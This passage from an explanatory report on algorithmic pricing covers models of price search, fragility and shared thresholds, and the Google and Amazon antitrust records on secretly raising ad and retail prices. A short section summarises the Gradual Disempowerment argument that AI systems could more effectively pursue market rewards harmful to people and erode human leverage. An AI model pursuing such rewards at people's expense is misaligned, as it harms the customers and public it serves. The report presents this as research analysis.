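The simplest reply is that slack is often waste. Suzuki recounts that economists who study conflicts between managers and shareholders associate a firm's spare resources with nice offices, excess pay and expansion into unrelated businesses. This contradicts the assumption that people always prefer more of each feature. Some studies of firms find that slack helps innovation or risk-taking, others that it hurts, and several that it helps up to a point and then hurts. Suzuki suggests that slack makes firms less keen to improve what they already do but freer to explore something new.

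Alexander also accepts that there can be too much slack. Xerox had a photocopier monopoly for decades, and its researchers invented much of the modern personal computer, but other companies brought it to market first. The reply is weaker for households, because a family that saves for a dental bill is looking after its own money and has no manager who could waste it at an owner's expense.

Competition can also return savings to buyers. If software reduces a grocer's waste and rivals force the grocer to pass on the saving, the household's bill falls. In the example, the total might grow from 10 to 12, so that a and b could both rise. This reply rejects the assumption that the total is fixed. It must also reject the N-firm model's assumption that each firm can choose x freely, because a firm whose software counts only a would take the extra units unless rivals could stop it. The reply therefore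 has to hold in each market separately. A landlord does not compete with an insurer, and a landlord with few rivals might charge more rent when groceries get cheaper.

A firm that values repeat custom wants customers who can still pay next year, so its goal in effect includes their reserves, contrary to the claim that it leaves them out. Zalando's managers did something similar when they put weight on sales as well as profit. Concern for the future is most likely to restrain a firm that accounts for much of its customers' spending. But it does not solve the problem of many firms, because the N-firm model already includes it. Every firm in that model wants the system to survive, but each counts only its own share of the loss, and nine of them still take 0.9.

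The last reply is that the law limits what a firm can do for profit, which in the theorem's terms means that the floor is not low. If a law kept b from falling below 3, the software would stop at (7, 3), where the true value is 3.04, still better than at the start. A floor of 5 would give the best possible result.

But laws often limit one kind of charge at a time. In the N-firm model, a cap of 0.2 per firm would hold a single firm well below the 0.5 it would otherwise take, but it would have no effect on nine firms that take 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total. Somebody would have to know the total to limit it, and there may be no single firm or regulator that sees all the bills. None of these models provides evidence on whether households and public services are losing their reserves.

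### Actors who profit from fragility

Some firms do better when their customers are financially insecure, contrary to another assumption of the argument from repeat custom. A lender that relies on late fees earns most from someone who never has the money when a payment is due but can pay a few days later. It earns little from customers who have plenty of savings or who go bankrupt.

Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, models an extreme case, an adversary that gains whatever other people lose by failing to cooperate. Suppose two players each earn 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each player gives the other's earnings a weight w relative to their own. If w is below 1/4, both refuse to cooperate, and if it is above 2/3, both cooperate. Between these values, each does what they expect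 the other to do, so cooperation can last but can also collapse. Hirota calls this range the fragile cooperation band.

If the adversary makes cooperation collapse, the players' combined earnings fall from 8 to 4, and the adversary gains 4. Suppose cooperation is becoming more valuable, so that a collapse next year would be worth 10 to the adversary. If it can pay 1 to keep the players in the fragile band, and would otherwise lose its chance, it does better to pay and wait, which leaves it with 9 instead of 4. In general, maintaining fragility makes sense if it is worth at least as much to the adversary as an immediate collapse and raises the value of later opportunities by at least its cost. Sometimes the adversary does best to stop intervening and resume later.

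Hirota presents the adversary as an ideal type, not a portrait of any real organization, but suggests that a social media algorithm built to maximize engagement could follow the same logic without hostility. Pricing firms are usually closer to what Hirota calls vested interests, which protect their own income. The lender wants the late fees and would gain nothing from customer losses that brought in no money. Hirota notes that one cannot tell which motive is at work from the fact that a bad situation persists. The model shows that keeping others fragile can be a rational strategy, but it is not evidence that any firm has chosen it.

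### If firms and governments needed people less

Competition, repeat custom and the law all restrain firms partly because businesses and governments depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this dependence. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. Past societies did terrible things to their members, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The paper warns that even this limit might disappear if machines did most of the work.

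They also argue that losses in one area would spread to others. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their incomes by voting. In the worst case, AI systems would compete with people for land and energy, and the price of necessities would rise beyond what many could pay, even as the economy grew.

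Kulveit and colleagues' most immediate claim about pricing is that where markets already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. That could happen without any fall in employment, and tests of AI agents that run businesses are direct evidence on the claim. Their larger forecast depends on machines replacing human labor across most of the economy. They put consumer spending at around 70% of US output and labor's share of output at around 60%. While those shares last, firms as a group will lose business if households run out of money, even if no single firm has much reason to limit its own charges.

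## How an algorithm finds the highest price people will accept

Pricing software usually has data only on whether a customer bought, and a sale reveals little about how much more the customer would have paid. To find the limit, a seller has to try prices that some customers may refuse. How close the seller gets to that limit depends mainly on how much a refusal costs and how soon the seller notices it.

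### Searching when every buyer has the same limit

Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton studied this search in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the paper started the field of learning from experience with posted prices. In its simplest case, a seller with an unlimited supply of an item, such as a song, offers it to one buyer after another. Every buyer would pay up to the same amount v, between 0 and 1, but the seller does not know v.

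If v is 0.73, an offer at 0.70 costs the seller 0.03, while an offer at 0.74 costs it the whole 0.73. It is therefore safer to approach the limit from below, in steps that shrink along the way. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, set out the procedure:

1. Start from a price of 0 with a step of 1/2.
2. Raise the price one step at a time until a buyer refuses.
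3. Return to the last accepted price, square the step and climb again.
4. When the gap between the highest accepted price and the lowest refused price is less than 1/T, where T is the number of buyers, charge everyone else the accepted price.

With 200 buyers and v = 0.73, the search goes like this:

| Step | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/4 | none | 0.75 |
| 1/16 | 0.5625, 0.625, 0.6875 | none (a buyer has already refused 0.75) |
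| 1/256 | ten prices from 0.6914 to 0.7266 | 0.7305 |

After 17 offers and three refusals, the seller charges the other 183 buyers about 0.727. Its regret is the revenue it would have earned by knowing v from the start, minus what it did earn:

regret = T × v − total revenue

Here that is 146 − 142.4, or about 3.6, and the three refusals account for 2.2 of it. The seller collects almost 98% of the most it could have earned.

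Squaring the step keeps the cost of each round of climbing low. Once the gap has narrowed to g, the next step is g², so the round takes at most 1/g offers. Each accepted offer is less than g below v, so all of them together cost less than 1. The refusal that ends the round costs v. Very few rounds are necessary, because the gap shrinks from 1/16 to 1/256 and then to 1/65,536. Regret is therefore at most

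(1 + v) × (⌈log₂ log₂ T⌉ + 1)

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. That is no more than 10 for 10,000 buyers and no more than 12 for a million. Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no method can avoid regret of the order of log log T in the worst case.

A seller could also halve the gap with every offer. This works as well as the more careful search for a limit of 0.73, but for a limit barely above 0.5 and 10,000 buyers, it would lead to 13 refusals instead of five.

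### Buyers with different limits

When buyers differ in how much they will pay, there is no single limit, so the seller looks for the price that brings in the most revenue. In the earlier example of five people buying a download, that price was $6, although one of them would have paid $10. The seller also learns much less from one refusal, because the next buyer might have accepted, so it must try each price many times.

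The seller then loses more revenue while learning, but still not much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives Kleinberg and Leighton's result that regret in this case grows with the square root of the number of customers. After 10,000 customers, the seller has lost roughly the revenue from 100 of them.

In *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), buyers fall into a limited number of groups, each with its own value. The seller can use the careful search to find those values and then compare the revenue at each. If the differences between groups are easy to detect, regret grows much more slowly than the square root of the number of buyers. In the worst case, regret still grows with the square root, even if the seller knows every group's value, because the seller doesn't know how many people are in each group.

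The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who never experiments, and always charges whatever has looked best so far, can stay forever at a price that is too low or too high.

### When a refused customer leaves for good

In Kleinberg and Leighton's model, a seller loses one sale when a buyer refuses a price, but a company may lose years of payments when a subscriber cancels. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) studies a company that deals repeatedly with customers who leave forever the first time it exceeds their limit. One example is a publisher deciding how many emails to send before a reader unsubscribes, and the same mathematics applies to prices.

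Suppose each customer has a fixed limit that the company cannot see. It does know F(x), the share of customers whose limits are below x. It might seem sensible to start low and raise the price for as long as the customer stays. Johari and Schmit prove that the company does best to pick one price and never change it. The best price is the x that maximizes

x × (1 − F(x))

Suppose the company plans to raise its price over time. The customer will pay x if their limit is at least x, which has probability 1 − F(x). So the company can expect x × (1 − F(x)) from that visit, whatever lower prices it charged before. If one price makes this amount as large as possible, the company should charge it on every visit. A low opening price earns less on the early visits without raising revenue later. Its only benefit would be information, which the company can't use because an acceptance leads to the next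 price it had already planned and the customer leaves after a refusal.

If customers' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(x) = x and the best price is 0.5. It brings in 0.25 per original customer on each visit, compared with 0.24 at a price of 0.4 or 0.6. Half the customers leave at once. Those who remain would pay up to 0.75 on average, so the price is well below most of their limits.

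The best price is 0.5, which loses half the customers, whether the company expects to keep its customers for a month or for 20 years. That changes if a customer's limit varies from visit to visit, perhaps with her mood or bank balance, because each visit then brings a new chance of losing her. If limits vary independently from visit to visit, the best price falls to about 0.24 when each payment is worth 10% less to the company than the one before, and to about 0.09 when each is worth only 1% less.

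In practice a company has to learn F from its customers. Johari and Schmit simulated 2,000 customers arriving one at a time and compared three ways of learning. The best one measured the limits of the first 110 customers and then charged everyone else a single price. Unlike the other two, it was given the revenue each price would bring from a customer who stayed, which was an advantage. Measuring a limit stands for raising the price little by little until the customer leaves, so a company using this method would drive away 110 people to learn what to charge the other 1,890.

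### Warnings that make testing worthwhile

Many customers complain, skip a purchase or ignore a few messages before they leave. These warnings let a company return to a price it knows is safe, which makes higher prices worth testing.

Suppose a customer has accepted a price of 0.5, and her limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Each payment is again worth 10% less than the one before. If the company charges her 0.5 forever, the payments are worth 5 in total. If it tries 0.6 instead, there is an 80% chance that she accepts and the payments are worth 6. If she refuses, she leaves and the company gets nothing more. Trying 0.6 is therefore worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, which is less than the 5 the company would get by staying at 0.5.

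Now suppose that half of the customers who refuse will give the company another chance. With those customers, the company loses one sale and returns to the price of 0.5, which leaves payments worth 4.5. The test is worth 4.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.25, so the company should try it. In this example, testing is worthwhile if more than about 22% of those who refuse would stay.

But the company should stop raising the price before it finds her limit. If she accepts 0.6, a further test at 0.7 would be worth about 5.9, compared with 6 for keeping the price at 0.6. Johari and Schmit call this partial learning. In their own calculations, a customer with a limit of 0.9 never sees a price close to it. They prove that a company should stop before reaching the limit even if nobody ever leaves, because at some point the possible gain from another test no longer justifies the risk of losing one sale.

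The chance of a warning also affects the first offer. The company should open above 0.5 if nearly everyone who refuses stays, but a patient company should open below 0.5 if nearly everyone who refuses leaves and only a few give warnings. *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021) models users who tolerate a limited number of annoyances before they leave. The platform narrows the range that could contain a user's limit, then stays at the lower end of that range.

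### Limits that move

The highest price a household will accept changes with its income, its other bills and what it is used to. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) studies a seller who deals repeatedly with one buyer, whose limit changes slightly between sales. Its main example is an advertiser whose bids depend on how much of the day's budget is left.

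Suppose the highest price a buyer will accept can change by at most 0.0001 from one sale to the next. The seller searches until it knows this limit to within 0.01, then charges the bottom of that range. Because the limit may rise or fall after each sale, the seller widens the range at both ends, which lowers the price. After 100 sales the range is 0.03 wide, and the seller searches again. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per sale is the square root of the maximum change per sale, or 0.01. This loss is 100 times the maximum change, and Paes Leme and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If the limit moves up and down at random, the loss is smaller, around 0.002.

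A seller can miss a rise in the highest price a customer will accept, because the customer keeps buying, whereas a fall eventually leads to a refusal. A seller who does not know how fast this limit moves therefore needs to test a price from the top of its range now and then. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) find that gradual changes in demand can cost a seller more than sudden ones, because the seller may not detect them.

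Paes Leme and colleagues assume that the seller's own prices do not move the limit, but those prices can raise it if customers get used to paying more. Suppose a customer leaves whenever a price is more than 5% above the one she last paid. A single rise of 25% would lose her, but five rises of 5% would keep her and leave the price about 28% higher. Raising the price slowly is then profitable even without warnings, because each accepted price raises the next limit. A firm that raises prices in small controlled steps, as Google did in its ad auctions, could be finding the limit, moving it, or both, and its sales figures alone would not show which.

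### Buyers who refuse on purpose

A customer who expects to come back can also lower the price that the software finds. In the earlier search for a limit of 0.73, suppose that one buyer makes all 200 purchases. She refuses the opening offer of 0.5, giving up a surplus of 0.23. The software then rules out prices of 0.5 or more, so she keeps a surplus of more than 0.23 on every later purchase. If she had answered honestly, she would have kept only about 0.003 on each.

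*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyzes this problem for online ad exchanges, where many auctions attract only one bidder. The usual measure of regret would miss the seller's loss, because if a buyer refuses every price above 0.1, then 0.1 looks like the best price in hindsight. The paper therefore defines strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the seller would have earned from a buyer who accepted every price up to her true limit.

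One proposed algorithm starts at the highest price, lowers it slightly after each refusal, and keeps it fixed once the buyer accepts. With 10,000 sales, each refusal would lower the price by about 1%. An honest buyer whose limit is 73% of the highest price would refuse 32 times. To bring the price down to half her limit, she would have to forgo another 70 purchases, which would not be worthwhile if she wants the product soon.

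The seller also loses sales while the price comes down, even when the buyer is honest. Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that if a method only lowers the price until the buyer accepts, its regret grows at least as fast as the square root of T. Their own method combines the faster search with a penalty. After a refusal, the seller offers the same price several more times before lowering it. If a buyer values each purchase 10% less than the one before, then savings that come after 20 repeats are worth only about 12% of their face value to her, so she has little reason to pretend the price is too high.

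These defenses work only if the seller is more patient than the buyer. Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer cares about later purchases as much as early ones, the seller's worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of sales, whatever algorithm it uses. An advertiser that buys thousands of ad slots a day may be able to get lower prices later by refusing early ones. A shopper who pays the same price as thousands of others usually cannot, because her refusal hardly affects what the software learns. She has more influence when prices are personalized, since her refusals can lower her own price. In the FTC staff's pharmacy example, a regular customer could skip a purchase and wait for a discount code, but not if she needs the medicine that day.

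### Limits that nobody can test safely

Some limits apply to something that many customers or firms share, such as public tolerance of a practice or the savings of a town's households. Crossing such a limit can do damage that lowering the price afterward would not undo. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) studies a similar problem with natural resources. In one example, several users draw water from a reservoir that saltwater will ruin if the water level falls too far. They know that their current use is safe, but not how much more they could safely take.

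As with customers who leave forever, small steps do not help, because the chance of crossing the limit on the way to a given level is the same in one step as in ten. Taking a little more without causing damage shows that the new level is safe, but not how close the limit is. Diekert proves that a single owner who values the present more than the future should take one step at the start or none at all, and then stay at that level. He points out that a 1983 study of haggling reached a related conclusion, that a seller who meets buyers one at a time and can commit to a price should make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

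The owner should take a smaller step when the safe level is already high, because there is more to lose. In one of Diekert's examples, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each user's benefit is the square root of what that user takes. Let s be the safe level and β the weight that the owner gives to next year compared with this year. The best step for a single owner is

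(1 − (1 + 2β) × s) / (3β)

or zero if this is negative. With β = 0.95, Diekert's formulas for one user and for ten give these results:

| Safe level now | One user goes to | Chance of collapse | Ten users go to | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 35% | 0.51 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 18% | 0.47 | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.44 | 6% |

Ten users go further for the same reason as the N firms drawing on one system. Their restraint is also fragile, because if each expects the others to take everything they can, each does best to do the same, and the reservoir fails. But ten users who already know that 0.45 is safe can all choose to stay there without being forced.

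Diekert concedes that few real resources show this pattern of one step followed by collapse or stability. Gradual steps can still make sense if damage rises steeply with the size of the overshoot, because small steps limit the harm. Steps are also gradual when something prevents a large one, and the total increase is then smaller. Walmart's pricing system caps how far a price can move in a day, which could have this effect if customers' tolerance had the kind of limit Diekert describes.

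### Damage that appears later

A delay between crossing a limit and seeing the result can mislead even a careful search. Suppose a company charges $100 a month and adds $2 every month until it loses customers. Its customers will not stay at prices above $110, but they need six months to find another supplier. The price passes their limit in month 6, at $112, but the company keeps raising it because no customers leave until month 12, when it is $124.

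Diekert argues that delay alone does not make it wise to experiment in several steps, because today's choices can't undo earlier ones, though it does make experiments more tempting because any harm comes later. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, reach a different conclusion for decisions that build up a stock, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. In their model, crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay, so past steps may already have triggered one. The best policy depends on how the stock reached its present level, and can be to stop experimenting and resume later. In an earlier version, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, Salanié and Liski (2019) found that the best policy could be rapid experiments followed by waiting.

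Repeated payments can gradually deplete a household's savings, so a price that looks safe after a month may become too high after a year, even if it hasn't risen further. A firm that waited to find out would give up the extra revenue from raising prices sooner.

### Which outcome to expect

Prices should come closest to the most each buyer will accept when sales are frequent, the seller sets a separate price for each buyer, and a refusal loses the seller only one small sale. Online advertising often meets these conditions, although large advertisers can resist by deliberately refusing prices they would otherwise accept. When many different buyers are charged the same price, the software can find the most profitable price while most buyers still pay much less than the most they would accept.

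Prices for subscriptions and rental contracts are more likely to stop rising well below what most remaining customers would pay, because a refusal can end years of income. But customers with the lowest limits can still be priced out. In the example with limits spread evenly from 0 to 1, the company makes more money by setting a price that immediately drives away half its customers, and those customers may have the least money to spare.

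Overshooting is most likely when several firms share a limit, or when the damage takes longer to appear than the software takes to raise the price again. Raising the price more slowly reduces the overshoot caused by this delay, even if no one knows where the limit is. If the company in the $100 example had added $1 a month instead of $2, the price would have been $117 when the first customers left, $7 above their limit instead of $14.

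## What records from Google and Amazon show about testing customers' limits

Firms rarely publish their price experiments, but lawsuits have made public internal documents from Google and Amazon that describe theirs. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. His findings of fact describe in detail how Google tested what advertisers would pay. The records on Amazon come mostly from two FTC lawsuits that have not yet gone to trial, so the FTC's account of them is still an allegation.

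### How Google's ad auction sets a price

When someone searches for running shoes, Google auctions the places for text ads on the results page. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and Google gives each ad a score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − blindness

Blindness is an estimate of what Google will lose later because people learn to ignore ads after seeing a poor one. The ad with the highest score gets the top place, and the advertiser pays roughly the lowest price per click that would still have won.

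Suppose a shoe brand bids $5 with a predicted click rate of 10%, a rival bids $4 with a rate of 8%, and blindness is 0.05 for both. The brand scores 0.45 and the rival 0.27. The brand pays about $3.20, the bid that would have matched the rival's score. This is called a second-price auction. If there is only one place for sale, an advertiser can safely bid the full value of a click to it, because its own bid does not set the price.

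Mehta found that Google had three "pricing knobs" that could raise the price:

- Squashing moves the runner-up's predicted click rate closer to the winner's. If Google treats the rival's 8% as 9%, the brand has to pay $3.60 for the same ad in the same place.
- Format pricing sets how much more an advertiser pays when its ad has extra features, such as additional links.
- Randomized second pricing sometimes swaps two ads whose scores are close. An advertiser that wants to be sure of the top place then has to outbid its rival by a wider margin.

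Jerry Dischler, who managed Google's ads business, testified that some changes had raised prices by 5% for the typical advertiser, and that such increases usually raised revenue. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* also quotes earlier testimony in which Dischler said he had no reason to doubt that a 15% increase would be profitable.

### What the experiments measured

In one experiment, Google charged 15% of advertisers much higher format prices for six weeks. Advertisers cut back, but half the revenue gain lasted. Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the government, explained that this meant a 10% price increase would raise Google's revenue by 5%.

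Suppose an advertiser buys 1,000 clicks at $1 each. If the price rises to $1.10 and the advertiser ends up spending $1,050, it buys about 45 fewer clicks, an elasticity of roughly −0.45. An extra click costs Google very little to supply, so raising the price increases profit as long as clicks fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. By this estimate, Google's prices were still well below the most profitable level. The estimate is rough, partly because the advertisers in the test were competing with others who still faced the old prices. They might have responded differently if everyone's price had gone up.

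Six weeks might also have been too short to detect advertisers who leave slowly. Google checked this with a longer experiment. According to a 2019 document, the result was reassuring because advertisers' spending held up as well as in the six-week tests. Another Google study found that advertisers notice price changes and react to them within six weeks. So Google had better evidence about delayed losses than a shop that tests a price for a few days.

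Google also found that randomized pricing raised the price of a click on the top ad by 5.91% on computers and 4.85% on phones.

### A ceiling, and how to approach it

The first agenda item in a 2017 Google document was whether the company wanted to raise prices at all. One commenter proposed that the right price, under perfect pricing, would be "1 penny less than the breaking point", and estimated that the advertiser was paying at least 20% less than it was willing to pay.

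A Google strategy paper from 2018 described a price level above which advertisers might leave. The plan, under the heading "Control the walk", was to raise prices close to that level without passing it. Google's size made this much easier, because it could test a steep price increase on some of its many advertisers and learn how the rest would probably react.

The 2017 document described an increase of 10% as "believed to be safe". One reason was that advertisers responsible for half of all spending already saw their prices move by more than 10% in an ordinary week. Another was that Google had made changes of 15% and "heard nothing". A change called Gamma Yellow had raised prices on phones by 20% on average.

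Mehta found that Google deliberately kept its price increases small enough for advertisers to mistake them for normal auction noise. Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed prices rising but did not realize that Google was responsible, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*, a trade-press report. Advertisers had little reason to complain to Google about increases they blamed on other bidders.

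Google therefore had two limits to watch. One was the price at which advertisers would spend less or leave, and the other was the size of increase that they would recognize as Google's doing. Raising prices in small steps helps a company stay under the second limit, even when it doesn't reduce the risk of reaching the first. Small steps can also add up, since two 5% increases a year would more than double a price in eight years. The Justice Department told the court that the price of a click on Google's search ads had more than doubled. Google's economic expert, Mark Israel, agreed that average prices, before adjusting for inflation, had risen over the past decade, but said that the size of the rise depended on the index.

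### Google's defense and the remedy

Adam Juda, a Google vice president, said he would describe the changes less as raising prices than as finding "better prices or more fair prices", which were higher than before. His argument has some merit. In the example, the shoe brand values a click at $5 but pays $3.20 only because its rival is weak, and it is not obvious that the brand deserves the whole difference. But when Google raises the price to $3.60 through squashing, the brand gets nothing more for its money, so the increase is extraction in the sense defined earlier.

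At the end of the trial, Google's lawyer John Schmidtlein argued that prices rise in competitive markets too, and that the government had to connect the increases to the conduct it called illegal. Digiday's *Google's antitrust trial spotlights search ads* reports that he also said Google finds it very hard to know what a winning bid is worth to an advertiser. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2017 estimate that an advertiser was paying at least 20% below its limit, though that estimate came from a planning document and may well have been wrong.

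Mehta was not persuaded. He concluded that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" (US Department of Justice, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*).

Mehta's remedy on ad prices was mild. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025), he ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it could not raise prices "by secretly fine-tuning" them. The judgment will last six years and does not cap prices or forbid experiments. Mehta also declined to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches, because the government had not shown that this would promote competition. Advertisers will learn that an auction has changed, but may still find it hard to work out how much the change has cost them. Their ability to notice price increases was the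 limit Google had worked around most successfully, and disclosure does make it harder to pass off a large increase as noise.

### Project Nessie

Google's experiments tested how its own customers would respond. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon began testing rival online stores in the early 2010s to see whether their pricing software copied the prices of goods that Amazon itself sold. The software often did, and the stores matched Amazon's price even when Amazon raised it.

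The FTC alleges that Amazon then built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to make use of this. For each product, Nessie predicted whether the store with the lowest price would follow an increase. Amazon raised prices where this was most likely and kept the higher price if the other store followed. Until the other store reacted, shoppers could find the product cheaper elsewhere. Amazon allegedly considered this risk worth taking if rivals followed at least 20% of the time.

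A threshold as low as 20% can make sense. Suppose Amazon sells 100 units a day of a product at $20, the same price as its rival, and each unit costs it $16. Its profit is $400 a day. It then raises the price to $22. If the rival follows, Amazon sells 95 units a day and makes $570. If the rival stays at $20, Amazon sells 60 and makes $360. With a 20% chance that the rival follows, the increase adds an average of $2 a day to Amazon's profit, because a 20% chance of gaining $170 is worth $34 and an 80% chance of losing $40 costs $32. The average gain is larger if Amazon quickly returns to $20 when the rival does not follow, because the losses then last for days and the gains for months.

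According to the FTC, Nessie reduced Amazon's revenue in 2015 but added $363 million to its profit. Amazon calculated that the extra profit from 2016 through 2018 was more than $1 billion. In April 2018, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set.

If the FTC is right, Nessie found products for which a rival's software was set to match Amazon's price, not undercut it. By raising other stores' prices, Amazon would also have raised the most its own customers would pay, because they could no longer find the product cheaper elsewhere.

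Public attention seems to have been the main limit on when Nessie ran. The FTC alleges that Amazon kept changing which products Nessie covered in order to avoid a backlash, and paused it during the holiday season and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". In January 2017, after one such pause, Amazon ran it on twice as many products as before to recover the profit it had missed. Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. The last pause came after regulators, including the FTC, had begun to look at the company's practices.

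### Amazon's answer and the state of the case

When the details became public in 2023, an Amazon spokesman said that the FTC had mischaracterized Nessie. He said the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon had scrapped it years earlier because it did not work as intended. Price-matching software can produce absurdly low prices when two programs keep undercutting each other, but the FTC alleges that Amazon was already making a profit on the products whose prices Nessie raised. Amazon's cost records for those products should show which account is right.

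Amazon argues more broadly that the FTC has confused "common retail practices" with illegal conduct and has not identified harm to consumers, as the journalist David Shepardson reported. Amazon (2024) told the court that it matches rivals' discounts and recommends competitively priced offers. The judge has already rejected a side claim in the lawsuit, finding nothing "unconscionable" about Nessie and nothing deceptive about hiding it, according to the legal news service Law360. The FTC's own claim, that Nessie was an unfair method of competition, is a different legal question.

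The trial is due to begin on March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Judge John Chun will decide the case without a jury. Both sides filed answers to each other's pretrial requests on November 25, according to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026). The trial date could still change, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone it because a related California trial may not start in January as planned.

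### Amazon's own ad auctions

On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon again, this time over ads. The allegations resemble the findings against Google, except that Amazon allegedly went much closer to the limit of what customers would bear.

Amazon told advertisers that it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner paid about a cent more than the next-highest bid. According to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* (2026), the complaint describes a second stage that advertisers did not know about. Amazon's software estimated what the ad slot was worth and, if the estimate was higher than the auction price, charged that instead, up to the winner's own bid. In the shoe example, the auction price is $3.20 and the brand's bid is $5. If the software estimated the slot's value at $4.50, the brand would pay $4.50, and if the estimate was $6, it would pay its full $5 bid.

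In the autumn of 2020, advertisers paid their full bid on 4% of clicks on Sponsored Products, Amazon's largest type of ad. By 2024, they did so on about 80%. The rules Amazon had described encouraged advertisers to bid the most they would pay, so Amazon didn't need to find their limits by trial and error. An advertiser that bid its limit and paid the full bid kept no surplus.

Some advertisers may have fared worse. The FTC quotes an Amazon employee who wrote that many advertisers bid far more than they were willing to pay because they trusted the second-price rule. In February 2024, the chief executive of one advertiser asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 if his competitors were bidding $2 or less. He was told that the price generally depended on the next-highest bid, and he then bid $5 on every keyword.

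The FTC alleges that Amazon's main worry was that advertisers would find out and lower their bids. Buyers can defend themselves against pricing software in the same way by refusing offers on purpose, but advertisers will only think to lower their bids if they know that those bids set the price. According to an internal plan from 2024, Amazon was charging winning advertisers nearly as much as they bid, so it had little room to raise prices unless it could nudge them to bid more.

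Amazon paused Nessie during the holidays but raised its ad surcharges. Both choices would make sense if Amazon wanted to avoid notice. Reporters and shoppers watch retail prices closely in November and December, while advertisers expect to pay more then. An employee wrote that a 2018 experiment had shown Amazon's increases to be "masked by holiday increases in advertiser demand". The increases were nearly exposed in December 2021, when Amazon's auction team effectively removed a limit on the surcharge for each click. Prices jumped over the next five days, and more than 20 agencies and advertisers complained. Amazon's staff prepared a reply that attributed the increase to holiday shopping.

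Amazon denies that advertisers were harmed. Its figures show that the average price of a click on Sponsored Products search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 through 2024, while the share of clicks that led to a sale rose 24% between 2021 and 2025. It also points out that no advertiser pays more than its bid. The Star's *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026) reports Amazon's estimate that advertisers saved about $8 billion between 2021 and 2025.

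According to PPC Land, Amazon's and the FTC's figures differ because they use different baselines. Amazon compares its auction with one that would rank ads by bid alone, ignoring how relevant they are to the shopper. The FTC compares the final price with the one that Amazon's own auction had produced a moment earlier. Both could be right, because Amazon may have made its ads more valuable and then taken a share of the improvement that advertisers had been told they would keep. The FTC's comparison is the relevant one for the claim of deception.

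### How much of this was the software's doing

At both companies, software predicted how customers or rivals would respond, but managers chose the goal, the size of the increases and when to stop. In 2019 Google's managers declared a "code yellow" because search revenue was likely to miss its target for the quarter, and Dischler testified that he had tried to get creative to meet it. The FTC alleges that Amazon widened its use of Nessie in 2017 to help close a projected $450 million gap in operating profit. In January 2022 a senior executive, Doug Herrington, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie" again. These records are weak evidence that pricing software left to itself will gradually raise prices to the limit, but much better evidence that managers with a revenue target will use it to reach that limit.

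Few firms could copy what Google did. Juda told the court that he could think of nothing in Google's auction algorithm that took account of the cost of advertising elsewhere, and that he knew of nobody at the company who had analyzed ad prices at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A 2017 Google document described Japan as unique among its major markets because advertisers there split their budgets with a large competitor, Yahoo Japan, which put less pressure on prices in Google's auctions. A firm with several such rivals would reach its customers' limit sooner and have less room to test how close it was.

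The people paying were different too. Google's advertisers were businesses, and many could track what each click earned and cut their bids within weeks. The FTC argues that Amazon's advertisers largely passed their higher costs on to shoppers, but Amazon replies that the complaint cites no evidence of higher consumer prices. Nessie's alleged overcharge fell directly on shoppers. Someone buying a book once has no earlier purchase of it to compare the price with, and if she checks another store, Nessie may already have led that store to raise its price as well.

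## Who gains and who loses when prices vary by person

The records from Google and Amazon show how managers used price tests to raise revenue, but little about how the results differed between customers. Researchers have studied this more closely at three other companies. ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website, let two economists set a separate price for each new employer. Consumer groups compared the prices that different shoppers saw on Instacart, a grocery delivery app. In the UK, Uber drivers shared their records with researchers, who examined how fares and pay changed when Uber began to set the two separately.

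### A separate price for each employer

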